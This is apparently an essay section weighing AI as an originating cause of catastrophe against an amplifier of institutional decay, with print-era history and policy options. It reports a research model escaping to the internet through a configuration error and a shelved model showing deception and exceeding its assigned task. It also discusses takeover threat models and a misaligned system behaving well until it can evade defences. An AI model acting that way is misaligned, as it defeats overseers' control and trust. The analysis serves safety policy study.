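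INTERACTION applies the additive measure from the discussion of Worlds A and B to pairs of harms instead of to technology and fragility. The two uses are connected because, in Bales's view, some harms would reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality could produce a group of ambitious people who feel shut out of the elite and try to overthrow it with popular support. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain, where hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks. Rich people could retreat to private hospitals and gated communities and lose interest in solving public problems. Disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problems are.

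Bales drops his opening assumptions here and describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. A dictatorship or a few companies could concentrate enough power to keep control for a very long time. People could hand most important decisions to AI because groups that refused would lose out to groups that did not. AI systems might then pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing.

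The last route is an AI takeover, which would be easier in a society that was already in crisis and had given AI systems a lot of power. Institutional erosion can therefore support the takeover argument as well as being an alternative to it, because weaker defenders lower the level of capability that a misaligned system would need. A system that would have failed against the institutions of 2026 might succeed against weaker ones twenty years later.

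Bales concludes only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study. He has not shown that such a catastrophe is more likely than not, or even that the risk calls for preventive measures. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. He mentions in a footnote that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation and so reduce other harms, but he leaves such effects out of the model, so we can't use it to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

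### From decay to collapse

Kasirzadeh's own scenario takes place in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. It has five stages:

1. Institutions weaken over many years. Faked images and propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers turn household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
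2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
3. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow.
4. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems grow worse and spread to healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

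The scenario shows how the parts could fit together, but it does not isolate the effect of decay, because an attack that blacked out three continents would also do terrible damage in a well-run world. A better test would be to take a shock that societies have survived before, such as a regional blackout, and explain why it would now lead to collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and gives the example of Covid, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Covid is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it only weakly supports the claim that recovery would be impossible.

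*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But building advanced AI requires reliable electricity, international trade and investors willing to spend huge sums. If institutions decayed badly enough to threaten these, AI progress might slow, and the decay might slow with it. This is a stronger objection to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes than to gradual disempowerment, in which the economy could keep growing while people lost their influence over it.

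### How much of the risk could come from erosion

In World A, the imaginary world in which technology acts as an amplifier, AI raises the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 3% in a sound society and from 5% to 30% in a fragile one. These figures are invented, but they can show how much erosion might matter if every society starts out sound and some become fragile before the danger arrives.

| Situation | Societies that become fragile | Calculation | Overall risk |
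|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 90% × 1% + 10% × 5% | 1.4% |
| AI | 40% | 60% × 3% + 40% × 30% | 13.8% |
| AI, with repairs that prevent the extra decay | 10% | 90% × 3% + 10% × 30% | 5.7% |

AI adds 12.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and the repairs would remove 8.1 of them, or about two-thirds. Out of every 100 societies, 30 become fragile because of AI. Their risk is 30% instead of 3%, and this 27-point increase across 30 societies produces 8.1 extra catastrophes. AI would add the other 4.3 points even if it caused no institutional erosion.

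AI made 30 of the 40 fragile societies fragile, but an investigator who arrived after the disasters could easily miss this. Because 12 of the 13.8 catastrophes per 100 societies happen in fragile ones, the investigator might conclude that bad institutions were the main problem and that AI merely exposed them. Northcott's rule about Rome is meant to prevent this mistake.

Whether AI counts as an amplifier also depends on when the investigator checks the institutions. If the investigator checks just before the catastrophe, AI counts as an amplifier, because it does most of its harm in fragile societies. If the investigator checks at the start, when every society is sound, AI looks like an originating cause, because it raises the risk nearly tenfold.

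The 8.1 points depend on AI's direct dangers also being present. If developers first removed those dangers, so that AI still eroded institutions but added no other risk, the overall risk would be 60% × 1% + 40% × 5%, or 2.6%. Preventing the erosion would then avert only 1.2 points, because fragility is much less dangerous in World A when there is no dangerous technology to go with it.

### Was the decline already under way?

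Critics can reply that institutions were in trouble long before AI. In 1958, when pollsters first asked, about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. That share was down to about a quarter by 1980 and about a fifth in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so AI chatbots can't explain most of the fall. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and they cite the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that Americans began withdrawing from community life in the 1960s.

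The legal scholar Paul Horwitz makes this objection in a 2026 review of their article for Jotwell, an online law journal. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* protested against the paper's opinion editor, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz sees this as evidence that respect for institutional roles had already broken down, and he suggests that AI may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". But he notes that the protest was especially strong among young reporters who had come up on the internet side of the paper. If online work had changed their attitudes, this part of the decline was an effect of computers, which Palmer treats as the same technology as AI.

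AI could also erode institutions that were already declining, by making them decline faster. To see how much an older decline matters, suppose in the invented example that 35% of societies would have become fragile without AI, instead of 10%, and that 40% still do with it. The risk without AI is now 2.4%, so AI adds 11.4 points instead of 12.4. Only 1.35 of those points come from erosion, compared with 8.1 before. AI therefore adds almost as much risk as it did, but nearly all of it now comes from amplification. Repairs that reduced the fragile share to 10% would still avert 8.1 points, whatever had caused the decay, but restricting AI would do little to stop institutions from becoming fragile.

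A second objection is that the effects researchers have measured are small. Bales wrote in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little impact on elections so far, and the small effect in the eight-week chatbot experiment is consistent with that. Defenders of the erosion argument can answer that small losses add up. An agency that loses 1% of its remaining capacity every year still has 74% after thirty years, while one that loses 3% a year has 40%. The difference between the two rates might be too small to notice in any single year.

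Small losses do not always accumulate. Agencies can retrain staff and rewrite bad rules, and the effects of persuasion mostly fade. Kasirzadeh recommends monitoring for signs that society is approaching a critical threshold, but she accepts that identifying those signs is still an open problem. Until someone measures the accumulation, the small effects are some evidence against rapid erosion, but they neither rule out slow erosion nor support it.

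AI may also strengthen institutions. In his reply to Hartzog and Silbey, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, suspects that they are comparing AI with institutions as they ought to work instead of as they do (Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces his summary). One of his examples, which Horwitz reports, is that people who can't afford a lawyer often have no realistic alternative to imperfect help from AI. Hammond expects AI to "unlock new institutional forms" for dealing with the harms it causes, and Bales accepts that it might make governments more capable.

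Hartzog and Silbey consider some of these benefits. They discuss proposals to use AI only where officials can check its work and a named person stays accountable, but they doubt that such safeguards would survive the pressure to save time and money. This prediction about incentives may be true of only some organizations. A well-run court might keep its safeguards while an overworked one dropped them. AI would then widen the gap between good and bad institutions, which looks more like amplification than the general decay they predict.

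More capable institutions are not necessarily sounder. A government might use AI surveillance to collect taxes and catch criminals more efficiently, but also to silence the people who would have exposed its mistakes. A single score for institutional quality could hide the harm, because the gain in efficiency would offset the loss of accountability.

### Evidence that could separate the two

To distinguish erosion by AI from a decline already under way, researchers would need records of the same institutions from well before they adopted AI. Surveys of trust are useful but not enough, because trust can fall when people learn about real failures and rise when propaganda works. Direct measures of performance would be better, such as how often higher courts overturn a court's decisions or how long a hospital takes to restore services after a computer failure. Regular drills with the AI switched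 off would show whether the staff could still do essential work.

Researchers could compare courts that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late. Suppose, with invented figures, that some courts adopt AI in 2027, and the share of their decisions overturned on appeal rises from 8% to 14% over ten years. If the share rises from 8% to 11% in similar courts without AI, then 3 of the 6 points are probably due to a decline that began before AI. Researchers who looked only at the courts with AI might attribute all 6 points to it.

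That conclusion would be justified only if both groups had been changing at the same rate before 2027. Courts that were already struggling might be the first to buy AI, much as large cities were the first to attract printers. Researchers would therefore need a substitute for random assignment, like the deaths of printers that Dittmar and Seabold used. The date a court's old software contract happened to expire might work.

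Courts that later gave up AI would provide another test. If their decisions then improved, that would be good evidence that AI had caused the damage. If the decisions did not improve, the result would be harder to interpret, because AI might have done lasting harm or might never have been the cause.

The comparison could also understate the erosion AI causes. A court that uses no AI still has to deal with lawyers who do, and a flood of AI-written filings could slow every court in the country. Courts that use AI and courts that don't would then both get worse, and the difference between them would not include this shared decline.

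Gradual disempowerment would be harder still to detect, because it affects whole economies. Researchers might follow many countries for decades and check whether governments respond less to public opinion as taxes on wages make up a smaller share of their revenue. They would need to start while countries still differ widely in how much they use AI.

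## What early modern authorities tried: censorship, courts and religious peace

Early modern rulers had the same two kinds of remedy as governments that worry about AI, and they tried both, usually late. They tried to control the technology, in their case the press, and to repair the courts and treaties that were supposed to keep the peace.

### Licences and lists

Authorities could examine a text before it was printed or prohibit it afterwards, a distinction made in Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) traces papal control of printing back to 1479, when Sixtus IV let the rector of the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books. In 1501 Alexander VI ordered bishops and inquisitors to stop forbidden printing in Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg.

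From 1515 the Church required printers to get permission before publishing anything. In a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Palmer explains that the printer took the text to a bishop or an inquisitor, who read it for heresy. If he approved, only that printer could publish it, and the printer could use the record of approval to sue anyone who brought out a rival edition. Printers therefore had a reason to cooperate, and Palmer considers this arrangement the first version of copyright. Approved books could also be very profitable. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who published more than forty editions of one official prayer book.

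The authorities needed lists to prohibit books after publication. The University of Paris issued the first formal one in 1544, and other universities, cities and inquisitions followed. The first papal Index of Prohibited Books, in 1559, listed about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were on the list only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and scholars objected, and a papal commission produced a revised Index in 1564. Rome considered it binding everywhere, but France and most of Germany never accepted it.

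Even where a ruler accepted the rules, inquisitors usually depended on him for money, guards and jails. Palmer describes inquisitors who complained that a duke was protecting the heretics at his own court. Venice, one of Europe's largest printing centres, had very little censorship until 1547. Comino, Galasso and Graziano, in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, attribute the change to a sudden shift in Europe's balance of power that altered the republic's relations with the pope. Venetian officials then searched shops and the customs house, fined booksellers and burned their stock.

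Printers could leave a hostile city for another. After the Paris list appeared, some of the city's book trade moved to Lyon and other provincial towns, where the Paris theologians could not enforce it. Palmer told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Inquisition never managed to arrest printers, because they employed the people who carried news between cities and so always heard first. She exaggerates, since the Spanish Inquisition did prosecute printers, but her explanation makes sense for Germany and Italy, where a printer could reach another ruler's territory in a day or two. Pamphlets were even harder to control than books, because printers could produce them overnight and leave their names off.

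### Did the lists work?

Becker and colleagues tested this by combining the lists with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed up to 1650. They identified 2,118 forbidden authors, who accounted for 13.5 percent of the editions. For each list, they took the cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued it and checked, decade by decade, which authors each city printed. They then compared how printing changed for listed and unlisted authors over the same years. A general loss of interest in older writers should have reduced printing of both groups.

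The table shows the chance that a city printed a listed author at least once in a decade, and how much that chance changed relative to unlisted authors.

| List | Chance before the list | Change, all cities | Change inside the issuer's territory | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 points | −2.1 points | −1.3 points |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 points | −2.5 points | −1.0 point |
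| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 points | −3.0 points | −1.2 points |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 points (could be chance) | −1.2 points | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The Paris list cut the chance by about two-thirds, a large effect given that many printers could evade it by moving. The first three lists also had smaller effects outside the territories that issued them, according to figures from Becker and colleagues, although their conclusion says that lists worked only within those territories. They found almost no change after the Spanish list of 1551, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had already been prosecuting authors and printers for decades. Spanish printers published at most one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period.

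The later lists did little against Protestant authors, whose works had plenty of printers in Protestant towns by then. The Rome and Parma lists still reduced the printing of Catholic dissenters, but the Antwerp and Munich lists had no clear effect on Protestants. Censorship could help keep a Catholic area Catholic, but it could not win back an area that had already become Protestant. It also came too late to show whether it could have prevented the split. When the Paris list appeared in 1544, 27 years after Luther's theses, many German cities were already Protestant. The study counts what printers produced, not what people read, so it misses books smuggled in.

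Censorship had drawbacks for the places that enforced it. Catholic German cities that printed more forbidden books also attracted more people who later appeared in the national biographical dictionary. The link may not be causal, since tolerant cities could have appealed to both printers and thinkers. Becker and colleagues also report that cities that defied censorship grew faster, but this result is less secure because they link growth to a rising share of forbidden books, while the formula they print measures a falling share. In a later summary, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) call censorship a "mixed blessing" for the Church, which quelled dissent but lost creative people.

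Some effects of censorship were unexpected. After the trial of Galileo in 1633, inquisitors in Rome decided they had a duty to check whether the books they examined were true, so they repeated the experiments in them. Palmer, citing another historian's research, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that their laboratory was the most extensive in Europe in the late seventeenth century, and she credits them with inventing a kind of peer review.

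She also argues that censors always worry about the wrong books. Her example of an eighteenth-century raid on an illegal bookshop in France supports this well, since officials hardly minded the works of Voltaire and Rousseau but were furious about treatises by Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement. Her example of an early list that printed the names of the worst heretics in capitals is weaker. The list gave this treatment to Protestant theologians such as Calvin but not to Machiavelli, which was a sensible choice if the danger was religious war.

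### Two attempts at religious peace

In 1555 the princes of the Holy Roman Empire agreed the Peace of Augsburg, which changed the rules for living with religious division rather than controlling the presses. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Imperial cities that already had both faiths were supposed to keep both. The settlement fell short of modern toleration, but it gave each side less reason to fear the other, and the Empire avoided a general religious war for 63 years. France had no comparable settlement, and its civil wars began in 1562.

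The peace had gaps that became more serious as circumstances changed. It did not cover Calvinists, who were few in Germany in 1555, but in the 1560s the ruler of the Palatinate, one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, adopted Calvinism. The peace also required any bishop who became Protestant to give up his lands, a clause the Protestant princes had never accepted. The archbishop of Cologne converted in 1582 and tried to keep his territory. Since he was also an elector, his success would have given Protestants a majority in the next imperial election. Bavarian and Spanish troops helped drive him out.

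Settling disputes like this required a court that both sides trusted, and the Empire gradually lost one. In 1588 the commission that reviewed judgments of the main imperial court stopped meeting, because Catholics refused to sit with the Protestant who governed the archbishopric of Magdeburg. More cases then went to the emperor's own council, which Protestants considered biased. In 1607, after a riot against a Catholic procession in the mostly Protestant city of Donauwörth, the duke of Bavaria occupied the city on the emperor's orders and made it Catholic. Protestant princes formed an alliance in 1608 and Catholic princes one in 1609, so both camps were already organized for war when the Bohemian nobles rebelled in 1618.

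The treaties of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, fixed many of these faults. They gave Calvinists the same legal standing as Lutherans. The two sides settled their disputes over seized monasteries by agreeing to restore church property and public worship to what they had been in 1624. A prince who changed his religion could no longer make his subjects follow him. When the imperial assembly discussed religion, its Catholic and Protestant members met separately and had to reach an agreement, so neither could outvote the other.

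The Habsburgs exempted most of their own lands, and persecution continued in some places. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered the expulsion of about 20,000 Protestants. But the Empire never had another religious war on anything like that scale, even though printing kept growing and Leipzig had a daily newspaper by 1650.

The rules may explain only part of the treaty's success. By 1648 every party was short of money and soldiers, and thirty years of fighting had shown that nobody could win outright. The same treaty might have failed in 1618, when both sides still hoped to win.

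### How courts stopped the witch trials

The witch trials are a clearer test, because in some places they declined while the books that encouraged them remained available. The *Malleus maleficarum* was still being printed in the 1660s, and French judges could also read newer manuals by French writers, who had to argue for special procedures because the ordinary ones protected the accused. The jurist Jean Bodin complained that under regular procedure not one witch in a million would be punished. A higher court that insisted on regular procedure could therefore stop most executions without banning a book or denying that witches existed.

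The Parlement of Paris, the highest court in France, became much less willing to uphold death sentences for witchcraft. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) reports that the court upheld 74 of the 249 such sentences that reached it before 1600, and only 4.7 percent of those between 1611 and 1640. In 1588 it banned testing suspects in water and proposed that every witchcraft case go to appeal. The religious wars then reached Paris and delayed the judges' return to the question until 1594.

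Local judges had reasons to be less strict. Their neighbours wanted witches punished, and refusing could cost them their authority. But each trial also spread fear to the next district. Johnson and Koyama describe this with a model of two regions. Let s be how far a court bends the rules, and let the local demand for trials be

d = q + b × (s in the other region)

where q is the fear that exists anyway and b is how strongly fear spreads. A local judge minimizes (s − d)² + g × s², where g is the cost of disorder and expense. If both judges act separately, each ends up at s = q ÷ (1 + g − b). A central court adds up the losses in both regions, so it counts the fear that each trial exports. With invented values of q = 10, g = 1 and b = 0.5, the local judges settle at about 6.7 and the central court at 4. The central court is stricter even though it believes in witches just as much.

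To test the idea, Johnson and Koyama used royal tax receipts per person to measure how firmly the central government controlled each region. Collecting taxes required uniform, properly enforced legal procedures, which also made it hard to convict people of witchcraft. They compared 21 regions over three periods between 1550 and 1700, allowing for lasting differences between regions, nationwide changes and the growth of towns. When tax receipts in a region rose by one standard deviation, the number of witch trials fell by about half. Twelve of the regions held trials in the first period, seven in the second and three in the last. The result changed little when they left out Paris or Alsace, which had unusually many trials.

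This is good evidence that trials and central control moved in opposite directions, but it is less clear that one caused the other. A handful of regions held most of the trials, and a king gaining control of a province might have raised taxes and disciplined its judges for separate reasons. The study also found a large decline that taxes do not explain and whose cause was common to the whole country. After allowing for taxes, trials in the last period were at about 23 percent of their level in the first.

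Johnson and Koyama doubt that witch trials declined because educated people stopped believing in witches, since many of them continued to believe. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone still wrote that denying witchcraft contradicted the Bible. Officials who stopped trials were often more worried about disorder than about whether witches were real. In 1670 an apprentice weaver toured up to thirty villages in south-west France and identified 6,210 people as witches. Louis XIV's finance minister, Colbert, had him locked in the Bastille and annulled the prosecutions, on the grounds that they broke the rules of justice and would disturb most of the province.

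Historians have not settled why the witch trials declined. In a volume by Ankarloo, Clark and colleagues, the historian Brian Levack considers judicial caution, changing beliefs, and religious, social and economic change. Hannam points out that it is unclear whether something new ended the trials or their original causes had faded. *Witch Trials* (2018) offers another economic theory, and notes that 60 percent of prosecutions took place between 1560 and 1630, when Catholics and Protestants were competing most fiercely. If that rivalry drove the trials, religious peace could have helped to end them. But peace can't be the whole explanation, because the Parlement of Paris was already rejecting nearly all death sentences for witchcraft before the Peace of Westphalia.

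Comparisons between countries suggest that central courts restrained witch trials. The Holy Roman Empire had a supreme court but never developed an effective way to appeal witchcraft cases to it. In the half-century after 1580, the villages and small towns of what is now the Saarland executed more than five times as many people for witchcraft as the Parlement of Paris, whose jurisdiction covered about half of France. The lack of effective appeals may also help to explain why self-governing imperial cities were so much more likely to start trials. In Spain, the centralized Inquisition told its officers to look for natural causes first, and trials largely ceased after 1611.

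Judges in Paris and in the Saarland had access to much the same witch-hunting manuals, but the manuals seem to have done far more harm where no higher court could overrule a frightened village. This is what we would expect if print amplified existing fragility. The witch trials support that view better than the Reformation does, although the two regions also differed in other ways.

### Remedies and speed

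The French judges curbed the witch-hunts by controlling a later step, the death sentence, without needing to know whether the *Malleus* had started them. The treaties of Westphalia likewise left Luther's ideas and the presses in place. So even if print was a major cause of the upheavals, controlling it was not necessarily the best remedy. But the courts' success does not show that print was harmless.

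These remedies took a long time. The Peace of Augsburg came 38 years after Luther's theses, and the Peace of Westphalia 131 years after them. The Parlement of Paris began to tighten its rules about a century after Kramer published the *Malleus*. Tens of thousands of people died in the witch trials, and millions in the wars, before better institutions were in place. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because the negotiators of 1648 had to see how Augsburg had failed before they could correct its faults.

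AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so institutions that learn at this pace would always be responding to systems no longer in use. And if one failure could permanently end human control, nobody could negotiate a second settlement. For harms that societies can survive, such as fraud or most cyberattacks, the French courts are a more useful example. A rule that limits what officials or companies may do with a technology can keep working as the technology changes, as long as someone with authority enforces it.

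The failures of censorship are also an uncertain guide to whether governments can control AI. A press was small and cheap, and any town could have one. Training the most advanced AI systems takes large data centres that nobody can move quickly, so governments may find training easier to control than printing. But once someone has copied a finished model, they can send it abroad faster than any printer could travel.

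How a strong government uses its power also matters. Louis XIV's officials stopped the weaver's witch-hunt in 1670, but in 1685 he revoked the edict that protected French Protestants, and perhaps 200,000 of them fled the country.

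## Where efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe should focus

A government worried about AI should compare how much risk each measure would avert for the money, trained staff or political support it needs, because the largest cause of a danger is not always the best place to act against it. A house may lose most of its heat through the walls, for example, but the owner should insulate the loft first if that saves more heat for the same money.

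In both of the imaginary worlds described earlier, removing the technology from a fragile society would lower the risk by 25 percentage points. Fully repairing the society's institutions would lower it by 27 points in World A, where the technology is an amplifier, but by only 5 in World B, where it is an originating cause. No government could do either completely, so the table shows what a limited budget might achieve. It assumes that effects are proportional, so removing a fifth of the technology's effect would lower the risk by 5 points rather than 25.

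| What the budget removes | Risk averted in World A | Risk averted in World B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the technology's effect | 5 points | 5 points |
| 5% of fragility's effect | 1.35 points | 0.25 points |
| 5% of the technology's effect | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |
| 20% of fragility's effect | 5.4 points | 1.0 point |

In World A, where fragility is the slightly larger cause, a government should still restrain the technology if its budget can buy either of the first two results. If the budget can buy either of the last two, it should repair institutions. In World B, restraining the technology is slightly better even when money spent on repair achieves four times as much.

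More generally, if a budget could remove either a share t of the technology's effect or a share f of fragility's effect, spending it on the technology would avert 25t points in both worlds. Spending it on fragility would avert 27f points in World A and 5f in World B. Repairing fragility is therefore the better use of the money in World A if f is more than about 0.93t, but in World B only if f is more than 5t.

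The assumption that a measure's benefit is proportional to how fully it is carried out fits some measures better than others. A water company that can run half its pumps by hand can supply roughly half the town in an emergency. But a ban on dangerous systems that covers nine out of ten developers may achieve very little if the tenth builds one. Early steps also tend to be the cheapest, so the best way to spend the next million dollars may differ from the best way to spend the next billion.

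### Measures that change the AI

Alignment work addresses the risk of an AI takeover most directly, because a system that pursues the aims its developers intend has no reason to escape their control. Current methods are imperfect, so developers also confine and monitor their systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and monitors everything its most capable ones do. The company says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

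In September 2026, these monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The monitoring worked, but the controls meant to keep the model off the internet had failed. This happened about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would evaluate its models and monitoring systems on site. The company also wrote, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wants these documents to become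 as rigorous as the safety cases (evidence-based arguments about risk) for aircraft and nuclear plants, but admits that this is difficult because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

A release standard sets out what a developer must show before other people can use a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. These thresholds mainly address threats from people misusing an obedient system, for example to attack a power grid.

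OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authority and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI was applying a release standard for misalignment, and this stopped a product it had planned to launch in October. Customers had only a short wait for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

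OpenAI can also relax its own standards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and then announce the adjustment. Rivals also disagree about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. If Anthropic is wrong, OpenAI's caution may do little to reduce the total risk.

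In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), asks Congress for mandatory rules for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. He also wants shared international standards for when development should slow or stop. Such rules would bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to want them, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

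The European Union already has mandatory rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). OpenAI's document explaining how it meets the EU's code of practice and a similar Californian law covers hacking, biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so the rules address several threats at once. The power to restrict sales is less useful against an agent that escapes during testing, before it goes on sale.

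The most drastic proposal in the United States is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 and that has not become law. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek agreements to extend the ban worldwide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

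This bill addresses the takeover threat model, but its definition of superintelligence is hard to apply. One part covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a lawyer could argue that this includes models already on sale. Another part covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This second part describes the danger much better, but inspectors can't safely test for that ability directly, so they would have to rely on signs such as hacking skill or resistance to shutdown.

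These measures do little about institutional erosion. Even a well-aligned, fully licensed AI system could leave a water company without engineers who can run the pumps by hand.

### Measures that change society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from an AI system to a disaster in five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, this does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Measures aimed at the technology itself act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues want more attention to the later steps, where society can adapt to whatever AI exists. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them abroad.

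- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and courts could punish offenders.
- Defence keeps the attempt from succeeding. The company could train its staff to recognize such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep false documents on its servers, so that the buyer would not know which designs to trust.

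Proposed remedies for attacks on infrastructure include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. For AI-made election propaganda, they include public investigations and, in extreme cases, a second vote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes measures that keep essential services running during a shock from measures that leave society less vulnerable to the next one.

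Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Any rule tied to a fixed level of ability will therefore cover more and more people, perhaps eventually individuals at home. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules for the most advanced models at any given time could remain workable, so they argue for adding adaptation to restrictions rather than replacing them.

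In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience should be the main defence against misuse. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have partly contained because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no such physical bottleneck, so controls would have to become steadily more intrusive, extending to licences for new models and bans on publishing them.

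This overstates the difference a little, since governments can find the data centres that train the most advanced models. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger for finished models and for older abilities, which soon become cheap to reproduce.

They also point out that software has survived a similar change. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that automatically find flaws far better than unaided people can. Defenders gained the most, because they know their own systems and can test them thoroughly. The change was still painful, and for a time teenagers could knock large shopping sites offline. The precedent is also weaker for AI agents, because the older programs mostly just found flaws, and a person had to carry out the rest of the attack.

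A biological attack can be disrupted at more points because the attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are asking for and who they are. These checks protect people whether a terrorist gets the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Lehane supported a Californian bill that would require them.

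Some organizations have started paying for repairs, mainly to software. In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the three best teams in its AI Cyber Challenge, which built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source programs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, begun in April 2026, offers up to $100 million in credits for using its model Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant programme important but insufficient, because many schools, hospitals and power grids have nobody to do the work. Credits for an AI model can help a hospital find security flaws, but someone still has to replace the vulnerable equipment without interrupting care.

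Governments may neglect resilience because it depends on so many decisions. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organizations have to act on the advice, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Priorities are also hard to set without measurements. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with particular shocks from AI before those shocks occur. This would also help researchers avoid calling a society fragile only because it collapsed.

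### Where resilience may fail

Repairing institutions achieves little in World B. This could happen in reality if, for example, the danger reacts to the defences. Engineers can plan for a flood because the water does not change in response to their plans, but a capable misaligned system might look for a way around each new barrier, and might behave well until it found one.

Resilience also includes recovery, but after a permanent loss of human control, nobody could carry out the remedies that Bernardi and colleagues describe. Most of the protection against an originating cause of this kind therefore has to come from preventing the first failure.

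Some adaptation might still help prevent a takeover. The avoidance measures that Bernardi and colleagues list include denying an AI system the resources it would need. Banks that check who controls an account and laboratories that check their customers would make those resources harder to get, much as they do for criminals. World B also compares fragile institutions only with ones that are sound by ordinary standards. Stronger defences than any country has now might work better, especially if they used trustworthy AI, but nobody has tested them against the kind of system the takeover argument describes.

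*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's picture of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policies may be right. It argues that if AI is unusually dangerous, it is even more important not to slow defences while adversaries improve their attacks. This is a good argument for building defences but a poor one for postponing alignment, because a misaligned system would be an unreliable defender.

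### How much time a restriction buys

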